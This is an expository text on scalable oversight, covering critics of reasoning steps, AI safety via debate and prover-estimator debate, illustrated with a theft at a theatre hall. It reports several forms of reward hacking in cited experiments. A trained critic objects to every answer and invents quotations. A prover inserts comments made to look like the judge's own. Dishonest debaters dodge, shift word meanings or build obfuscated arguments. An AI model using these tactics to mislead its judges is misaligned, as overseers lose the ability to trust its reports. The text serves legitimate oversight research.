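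Some premises cannot be checked. If Priya has moved abroad and nobody kept track of the door on other evenings, the committee cannot find out what "everything" covered. It can still treat the argument as unsettled and record a conditional answer that the thief had a key if Priya's remark included the door and she had in fact locked it.

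## Critics that attack individual steps

If 30 of 100 raters reject step 2 of the hall argument, the committee learns how many people doubt the step but not why. A *critic* is a person or model tasked with finding and stating the flaw in a prover's argument. The critic's reasons can change the raters' judgments, which a panel only counts.

### A case where the step fails

A critic's strongest objection to a doubtful step is a *counterexample*, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In the ChaosNLI example, the woman on the bench is wearing headphones, and the disputed conclusion is that she is listening to music. A critic could describe a woman who wears headphones with nothing playing, to block out traffic noise. Against step 2, the critic could describe a volunteer responsible for locking up who stacks the last chair and tells the caretaker she has "seen to everything",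 but forgets to lock the door.

Even raters who accept step 2 can agree that its premises are true in this story and its conclusion is false. That makes the story easier to judge than a complaint that the step is "a leap". The critic also doesn't have to show that the story is what happened on Friday.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters accept step 2 at first. Forty of them assumed without thinking that "everything" included the door, and they change their minds when they hear the story. The other 30 had already thought of such a case and still accept the step. The acceptance rate falls from 70 to 30 percent, so a majority vote of 25 raters now passes the step about 2 percent of the time instead of 98.

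The 30 who keep their verdict may have a good reason, because a far-fetched case refutes a step only under the strict standard of "follows". Under the looser standard, a counterexample matters only if such cases are common enough.

To persuade such raters, a critic needs evidence of how often the step fails. If the caretaker found the door unlocked after five of the last ten remarks like Priya's, the case no longer looks remote. A critic might find this out if it can search the group's records, but not if it can only invent stories.

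Counterexamples also fail when raters disagree about whether a vague word applies. A critic can describe a venue that holds 40,000, but raters will still disagree about whether that is "many people".

Nobody seems to have measured how many raters change their minds because the critic's case is new to them and how many had already dismissed it. Researchers could ask raters to list the ways a step might fail before showing them the critic's case.

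### What a critic gains by objecting

Nearly every step in an ordinary argument has a counterexample. Inferring from the unset alarm that the door was unlocked is right 95 percent of the time, but a critic can still describe a volunteer who locked the door and forgot to set the alarm. Whether the critic raises this case depends on its reward for objecting.

The table compares two rewards for a critic of step 2, assuming the prover's answer depends only on this step. The reward for persuasion is the share of raters who reject the step. The reward for accuracy is 1 for objecting when the prover is wrong, −1 for objecting when the prover is right, and 0 for silence.

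| Prover | Critic | Raters who accept | Reward for persuasion | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Silent | 70% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right | Objects | 30% | 0.7 | −1 |
| Wrong | Silent | 70% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Objects | 30% | 0.7 | 1 |

Raters see the same words whether or not Priya locked the door, so the objection persuades just as many of them either way. A critic rewarded for persuading raters therefore does best by objecting every time.

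A critic that always objects would not make the raters more accurate. Step 2 is right half the time, so raters without a critic accept a false conclusion in 35 percent of cases and reject a true one in 15 percent. If the critic always objects, the two figures swap and the total error rate stays at 50 percent. If it objected only when the conclusion was false, each figure would be 15 percent, but to do that it would need information about Friday night that the step does not contain.

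Constant objections to the alarm inference would do more harm. If they lowered its acceptance rate from 60 to 25 percent, raters would reject true conclusions 71 percent of the time instead of 38, while false approvals would fall only from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

The reward for accuracy avoids this. An objection to the alarm inference would earn 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 on average, so the critic would stay silent. But to give this reward, someone has to know whether the prover was right, and even that knowledge doesn't show which step was bad. A critic that attacked step 4 of the hall argument for a foolish reason would still earn the full reward, because the thief had no key.

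Criticism can also push a prover away from a right answer. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to respond to criticism of its answers to scientific questions, and sorts each case by whether the answer was right before and after the criticism. The reward can then differ between correcting a mistake and being right all along, and between giving up a right answer and being wrong throughout. Sorting the cases again requires judging which answers are right.

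### Early experiments with model critics

People who check a model's work often have to find its flaws alone, as in the trials by Kirchner and colleagues. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested whether a model could help. People listed as many faults as they could in short summaries of one aspect of a text, and those who also saw eight criticisms written by a model found about 50 percent more faults.

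But people who see more criticisms may also accept more bad ones. Saunders and colleagues note that counting criticisms does not distinguish a valid criticism of a poor summary from a misleading criticism of a good one. They therefore had some writers plant a hard-to-detect flaw in their summaries and describe the flaw. People found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's help and 27 percent without it. The writers judged 71 percent of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73 percent when they did not, so the help did not noticeably lower their quality.

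The model learned by imitating criticisms that people wrote. It received no reward for persuading anyone, so the experiment shows what a critic can contribute without that incentive.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic on human ratings of its criticisms. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described the bugs, and then rated criticisms of the altered code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63 percent of cases.

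Critics that found more real bugs also tended to report more invented or petty ones. When contractors could edit the model's criticisms, the edited versions contained fewer false objections than the model's originals, but more than criticisms contractors wrote alone. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between finding real bugs and avoiding false or petty objections would be best for training.

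The inserted bugs gave raters something definite to look for. When raters compared criticisms of unaltered code with no known bug, they agreed less often, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect the lower agreement was the cause. Raters may disagree in the same way about whether an objection to step 2 is good.

The critic also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the criticism at hand and in 24 percent of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second person rated "flawless" answers similarly low only 6 percent of the time. Some of the gap probably reflects real faults that the first person missed. But the 24 percent figure covers only answers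 the critic had flagged, and its criticisms may have made some reviewers too harsh.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Newer experiments often replace the human rater with a model that is weaker than the prover. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model served as both prover and critic, and the weaker one served as judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The critic could agree or disagree with the prover's answer, and the researchers did not train it to win.

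In three of the five pairs, the judge did better with the critic than when it heard only the prover defend its answer. It approved wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as without the critic. The critic often gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which a program failed or a worked example that a puzzle's proposed rule did not fit. Nobody can dismiss a failing input as a remote counterexample, because the program is supposed to work on every permitted input.

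In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had no useful knowledge to pass on. Once a critic had spoken, the judge also checked the answer itself much less often, and summarised the disagreement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the result fits the calculation for step 2, where an objection improves accuracy only if the critic knows something the rater does not.

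### A critic trained to persuade

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a prover and a critic together on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, which they left unchanged, judged each answer eight times. If it approved the answer six of the eight times, the prover received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic thus earned the reward for persuasion in the table above. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

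The critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, it learned to attack every solution, just like a critic instructed to make the strongest case against the prover.

Some of the critic's objections identified steps the prover had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The judge gave these quibbles a few votes but seldom a majority. In maths, a judge can often work out the answer and see that the quibble makes no difference. A judge of Priya's remark can't check this way, so similar quibbles might succeed more often.

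Despite these habits, the critic helped. A prover trained without one learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The prover's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a prover trained on the right answers. The critic helped more by keeping accuracy near its peak as training continued. Developers who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't drop soon after it peaks.

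The researchers first had to limit how much the critic could write. Without a limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers also weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the prover of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims.

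In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the right answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic improved slowly, although another version that only had to give its own verdict learned to classify solutions accurately. A critic can therefore detect a wrong solution and still struggle to persuade the judge.

### Checking the critic's objections

Developers can also have someone review the critic's objections. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a model to find faults in mathematical proofs. Their critic, which they call a verifier, lists a proof's faults and gives the proof a score s′ of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. The critic's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the score experts gave the proof. With this reward alone, a critic that gave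 a bad proof the right score could earn the full reward even if it invented the faults it listed.

To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model on experts' ratings of such reviews. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score, and then gives the review a rating *m* between 0 and 1. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the critic's reward became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

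The critic now gets no reward for a review that gives the correct score but lists only invented faults, if the second model recognises that they are invented. The average rating of the critic's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate. However, the second model supplied both those ratings and part of the reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write reviews that this particular model rates highly.

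The second model is instructed to treat a review that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors, so it guards only against false objections. To catch missed flaws, the method relies on the experts' scores and on running many reviews of the same proof.

Shao and colleagues later used these reviews to label new proofs without experts. They gave a proof the lowest score any review had given it, if enough reviews gave that score and the second model confirmed their objections. A proof received full marks if no review raised a confirmed objection. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This resembles a strictest-rater rule, but a veto counts only if it comes with a good reason. That requirement protects good proofs from careless vetoes.

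They argue that checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. That is plausible for a proof that overlooks a case, because a reader can check whether the case is missing. Stating the fault helps less with step 2. Everyone can confirm that a volunteer might say "everything" and forget the door, but the raters already disagreed about whether that possibility is enough to reject the step.

*RefCritic* (2025) judges objections partly by their results. It rewards a critic for judging a maths solution correctly and for comments that help a model repair the solution. An invented fault is less likely than a real one to lead to a better solution. In the hall argument, an objection to Priya's remark could be useful if it led the prover to look for other evidence and find that nobody had set the alarm. The test still needs some way to tell that the new argument is better.

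### Experts who disagree about a flaw

Most of these experiments concern code, maths or puzzles, where a test or an answer key can settle who is right. The summaries that Saunders and colleagues used leave more room for opinion, for instance about what a summary should mention, but the test of planted flaws again relied on faults inserted deliberately. None of the experiments tests a critic on inferences that careful raters are known to dispute.

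*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of subjects, with five datasets of long solutions in which experts had checked the reasoning or marked its errors. For one dataset, experts revised flawed solutions to science questions so that the errors would deceive non-experts. They were also told to include a clear first error that other experts would agree on, so the flaws were meant to be subtle but not borderline.

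Another of the datasets, CELS, contains 452 model-written arguments on law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Specialists read every sentence and reported anything illogical, untrue or misleading. Two people reviewed each argument on surgery and Lojban, and three reviewed each legal one. If only one reviewer objected to a sentence, Recchia and colleagues labelled it "ambiguous".

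| Subject | Sentences | Ambiguous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 522 | 103 | 20% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 308 | 16% |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 479 | 20% |

Some of these sentences are not borderline steps. One expert may have missed a plain error, or the two may have disagreed about a fact. Other steps are borderline but were not labeled as such, because so few reviewers often agree by chance. If two reviewers with the same habits as the earlier raters read step 2, both would accept it 49 percent of the time, both would reject it 9 percent of the time, and they would split only 42 percent of the time.

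Recchia and colleagues left the ambiguous sentences out of their tests of models because they wanted labels that experts agreed on. A model's score on CELS therefore doesn't show how it handles the sentences that reviewers disagreed on.

Even when experts agree that a sentence is flawed, they may give different reasons. In a separate check, a single legal expert correctly sorted 89.5 percent of sentences into sound and flawed, but described the same fault as the reference answer for only 58.7 percent of the flawed ones. A language model judged whether the descriptions matched, and it may have made mistakes. But if the legal experts did see different faults, rewarding a critic only for naming the reference fault would penalise many reasonable objections.

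The Lojban reviewers even disagreed about what counts as ungrammatical. One challenged 18 of the 48 questions because he thought neither answer was grammatical. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the relevant rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. A critic could therefore find every breach of that rule without settling which sentences are ungrammatical.

Researchers could test critics on disputed inferences by adding critics to the proposed experiment with settled insurance claims. Some raters would see only the steps, while others would see the same steps with a critic's objection. The steps would include some that led to true conclusions and some that led to false ones. If objections lowered acceptance of bad steps from 70 to 30 percent but of good steps only from 70 to 65 percent, the critic would be helping raters distinguish good steps from bad ones.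 If acceptance of both fell to 30 percent, the critic would only be making raters stricter.

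## How debate fails when the more persuasive side wins

A critic only attacks the prover's argument, but a debater also has to defend its own answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate before a human judge who knows less than they do. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which one gave more true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

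The proposal to train AI systems through debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies will usually lose, and training will favour honesty. In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because the debate follows a single line of argument until one side has no answer.

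A debate about a very long proof could narrow in the same way. One debater names the first faulty lemma, the other defends it, and they continue until they disagree about one inference simple enough for the judge to check.

Suppose Alice argues that the thief at the theatre group's hall had a key, and Bob argues that the thief had none. Bob knows that Priya forgot to lock the door but can't prove it, so he attacks step 2, where Alice infers that Priya locked it from her remark that she had "seen to everything". The debate has narrowed to the flawed step, but 70 percent of judges accept it. With a judge picked at random, Bob loses 70 percent of the time, although he told the truth and found the flaw.

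### The judge in the theory

Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that returns "true" or "false". Alice chooses a statement x to make H say yes to a question q, and Bob chooses a reply y to make it say no. Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that some statement x holds up against every reply y. Longer debates add more statements and replies. If both debaters play perfectly, a suitable H can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves.

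The theory requires H to give one fixed verdict on whatever the debate ends with. A person checking the score of a board game can do that, but the verdict on step 2 depends on who is judging. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to find out whether people are good enough judges.

### A test with pixels

The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. An honest debater and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify.

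| | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar need not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The first column of results shows how often the judge recognised the digit, and the other two show how often the honest debater won. Debate helped much more when the liar had to commit to one lie in advance.

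When the judge saw random pixels, it made mistakes on many digits, but the lies that still succeeded in debate mostly involved 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. These lies are relevant to the argument about borderline steps because the liar used genuine evidence but searched for the mistakes this judge was most likely to make.

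### When the judge follows the better speaker

When debaters argue in natural language, the judge may not be able to check what they say. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to beat the right answer on questions such as which of two immigration policies is better for society.

*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on work at OpenAI in 2019, describes the more persuasive side winning debates between people. The researchers gave two experts a tricky physics question, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One expert honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work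 reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to regain control of the conversation. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. The judge struggled to keep track of which objections were still unanswered.

The researchers therefore gave the debates a fixed structure. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, and the other debater objects to some of them. The next round concerns one disputed objection, and the winner of the last round wins the debate. A debater can no longer avoid an objection by changing the subject, but the outcome depends entirely on how the judge rules on one narrow point.

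Letting debaters quote a source text is another way to limit a good speaker's advantage. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns about reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used freer debates in which debaters could quote evidence and judges could take part. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend and did not require judges to vote against anyone caught in a lie. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues write that experiments from 2023 and 2024 gave some positive signs that debate makes judgments more accurate on standard datasets.

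If a judge can verify quotations, debaters can no longer dispute what the text contains. That would not settle the committee's dispute, because the notes contain Priya's exact words and both sides quote them correctly. The physics debates had no source text, so their judges had to assess the reasoning. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, judges could often check a critic's objection themselves, but no such check would show whether "everything" included the door.

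### Choosing the meaning of a word later

The fixed structure exposed a problem with ambiguous words. A debater can argue that X is true and that X implies Y, when X is true in one sense and implies Y in another. When the opponent attacks either claim, the debater picks the meaning that protects it. The argument about Dan shifts the meaning of "membership" in the same way.

In a physics debate, one dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't show that the water level rises. If it means the ice and the air together, the total displacement does not change. Honest debaters had too little space to reliably explain this switch in meaning to the judge.

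Barnes and colleagues' remedy is *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued and so can't fit its answer to later arguments. The opponent may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. Inconsistent answers give the opponent a contradiction to show the judge, while consistent answers commit the debater to one meaning, so the opponent can attack the claim that fails under that meaning.

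They illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The dishonest debater claims that there are five up to 10 (the right number is four), partly by claiming that two lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left. Cross-examination makes the dishonest debater say whether 5 is included, so the honest debater knows which part of the argument to attack.

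Cross-examination, like a definition, can establish what Alice means by a word but not what Priya meant, so the judges would still disagree about step 2.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Even with fixed meanings, a debater can hide an error in a long argument. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can work out which step is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that people could build such arguments for all the physics questions under study.

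For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors, and for some of these numbers nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. A dishonest debater can argue that such a number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

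Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that both debaters consider 50 percent likely, and claim:

- A
- if A, then F

Here "if A, then F" counts as false only when A is true and F is false. If A is true, the second claim is therefore false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true. So exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can then defend A with another uncertain statement, B, by claiming:

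- if B, then A
- if "if B, then A" is true, then A

When A is true, both of these are true, and when A is false, exactly one is false. The debater can divide the claim "if A, then F" in the same way. Ten rounds of division produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. An honest debater who has to guess finds the false one about 0.1 percent of the time.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody finds an error, because many correct arguments are long. The judge can't accept them all either, because some are obfuscated arguments that contain an error. Checking a few steps rarely shows which kind an argument is, because the steps of a correct argument all hold, and those checked nearly always hold in an obfuscated argument too.

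By contrast, Bob can find step 2 immediately and show it to everyone, but the judges disagree about whether it is a flaw.

### Errors that most judges share

Irving and colleagues already worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion. If the judge starts out believing a false answer, the honest debater may have to rely on premises the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges, but as with panels of raters, a vote doesn't correct a mistake that most judges make.

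*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting the debater who attacks the claim overrule the judge on up to that share of questions, using a rule the debater chooses. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, the claim survives only if some argument for it would still work with those judgments reversed.

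A low error rate on ordinary questions would not make debate safe, because, as UK AISI notes, debaters might concentrate on unusual questions that judges get wrong. Suppose people misjudge 2 percent of the questions they normally meet. If trained debaters learn to steer half their debates towards the kind of questions people misjudge, the judges will be wrong in about half the debates. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, though the digit experiment shows a small case of the same effect.

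### Where borderline steps fit

| Problem | Can the honest debater point to the flaw? | Why the judge may still be wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better speaker | Usually | The opponent distracts or misleads | Fixed structure, evidence that judges can check |
| Shifting word | Yes, once its meaning is fixed | Each claim is true on some reading | Cross-examination |
| Obfuscated argument | No | Nobody can show which step fails | Probabilities for each claim |
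| Shared error | Yes | Most judges make the same mistake | Let a debater overrule some judgments |
| Borderline step | Yes | Judges disagree about whether it is a flaw | Evidence about how often such steps fail |

Borderline steps partly overlap with shared errors, because if 70 percent of judges accept a bad step, the majority of a large panel will nearly always approve it. But the 30 percent who object still provide a warning, while an error that everyone shares produces no disagreement.

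The outcome can also depend on whose argument the judges examine. Suppose Alice relies on Priya's remark, which 70 percent of judges accept, and Bob relies on the unset burglar alarm, which 60 percent accept. Bob wins 60 percent of the time if the debate ends on his step, but 30 percent if it ends on Alice's. As a demanding test of their rules, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue. Alice would therefore have the judges examine her own bad step.

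Debate should still help with plain errors, because an opponent can point them out to the judge. Take the earlier example of 1,000 wrong arguments, 900 with a plain error and 100 with a bad borderline step. Suppose hurried judges accept 30 percent of the plain errors on their own but only 5 percent once an opponent points them out, and accept 60 percent of the borderline steps either way. Debate then reduces the number of wrong arguments they approve from 330 to 105, but the share of these that rest on a borderline step rises from 18 to 57 percent.

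The debaters can argue about more than whether step 2 "follows". Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines weak pieces of evidence, debaters should state how confident they are in each, so that an opponent can attack a claim only if it is overconfident. If Alice had to say how often people who make remarks like Priya's have locked up, Bob could answer with the caretaker's records, as a critic could.

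If there are no records, Bob could argue that the notes don't settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The judges' disagreement about step 2 would support Bob's case. But a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against the argument from the unset alarm, since 40 percent of judges reject that too. Debate is useless if debaters can win by claiming ignorance on every question.

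### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments. Bob no longer has to find the faulty claim. He only has to give reasonable probabilities, and Alice has to show where they are wrong. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice, the *prover*, states an answer, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
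2. Alice breaks the claim down into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until the last claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

Apart from an initial reward that depends on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with Alice's answer, Alice's reward in each round is

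w × a × (s − p).

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim. The number a is 1 if Alice says that p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she says it is about right. In the early rounds, s is 1 if a random draw from Bob's new probabilities makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't, so Alice gains by spotting inconsistencies between his estimates. In the last round, s is the human's verdict. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the weight w grows from round to round so that an honest Alice gains more by catching Bob late than she lost earlier.

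Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a low probability and each subclaim 90 percent. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average reward, before weighting, is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she gains nothing from hiding the flaw if she can't find it herself.

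Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her expected reward to roughly what she deserves for the accuracy of her answers. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each claim has few subclaims, but each additional subclaim multiplies the bound on his computation by about eight. Developers can't construct Bob's strategy the way the proof does, because they would need to know the right answers. Training would have to find it another way, and the paper reports no experiment testing whether it can.

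### Arguments that survive small errors

An honest Alice is sure to do well only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

ρ × ε.

For example, suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. For the claim to be false, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4, and the claim is certain to be false. Since 1 = 4 × 1/4, ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

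If an argument needs all q of its subclaims, ρ equals q, which is the worst case under Adams's rule for adding up uncertainties. The reward for honesty then gives a training signal no stronger than checking subclaims at random, so the protocol helps most when an argument has many pieces of evidence and still holds without some of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their paper. Barnes pointed out in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that an argument that needs every step to be correct did not qualify as stable under the earlier definition.

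If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol may reject her even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. They think people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on a combination of imprecise judgments.

The requirement could discourage a prover from relying on Priya's remark alone. An honest prover would look for more evidence, such as the alarm, a neighbour who saw the door open, and the lack of scratches on the lock. But several pieces of evidence add little if they all come from one unreliable source. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent, and leave the question open. The forum version of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that existing debate protocols have no good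 way to combine correlated evidence.

### A yes or no from the human judge

The protocol combines subclaims by a rule fixed in advance and uses human judgment only for the last claim. Step 2 would therefore need a subclaim stating its bridging premise, for instance that "everything" included the door. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the human as an *oracle* that gives a fixed yes or no to each question. Their theorem doesn't cover questions on which careful people disagree.

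Suppose the judge in the last round is a random person, and 70 percent of people accept the bridging premise. Bob knows that the premise is true only half the time, so he gives it 50 percent. Alice can say that his figure is too low and earn 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on average, before weighting. Bob avoids this loss by saying 70 percent. If 25 random people decide by majority vote, he should say 98 percent. The reward trains Bob to predict the judges' approval, even when he has a better estimate of the truth.

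A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised a related worry about judges who systematically rate positive-sounding claims as more probable. Irving replied that such a bias can make the full argument unsafe even before debate shortens it. A full argument about the theft, with a human verdict on every claim, would still contain the verdict on Priya's remark. If most people misjudge that remark, a more efficient way of choosing which claims to examine won't correct them.
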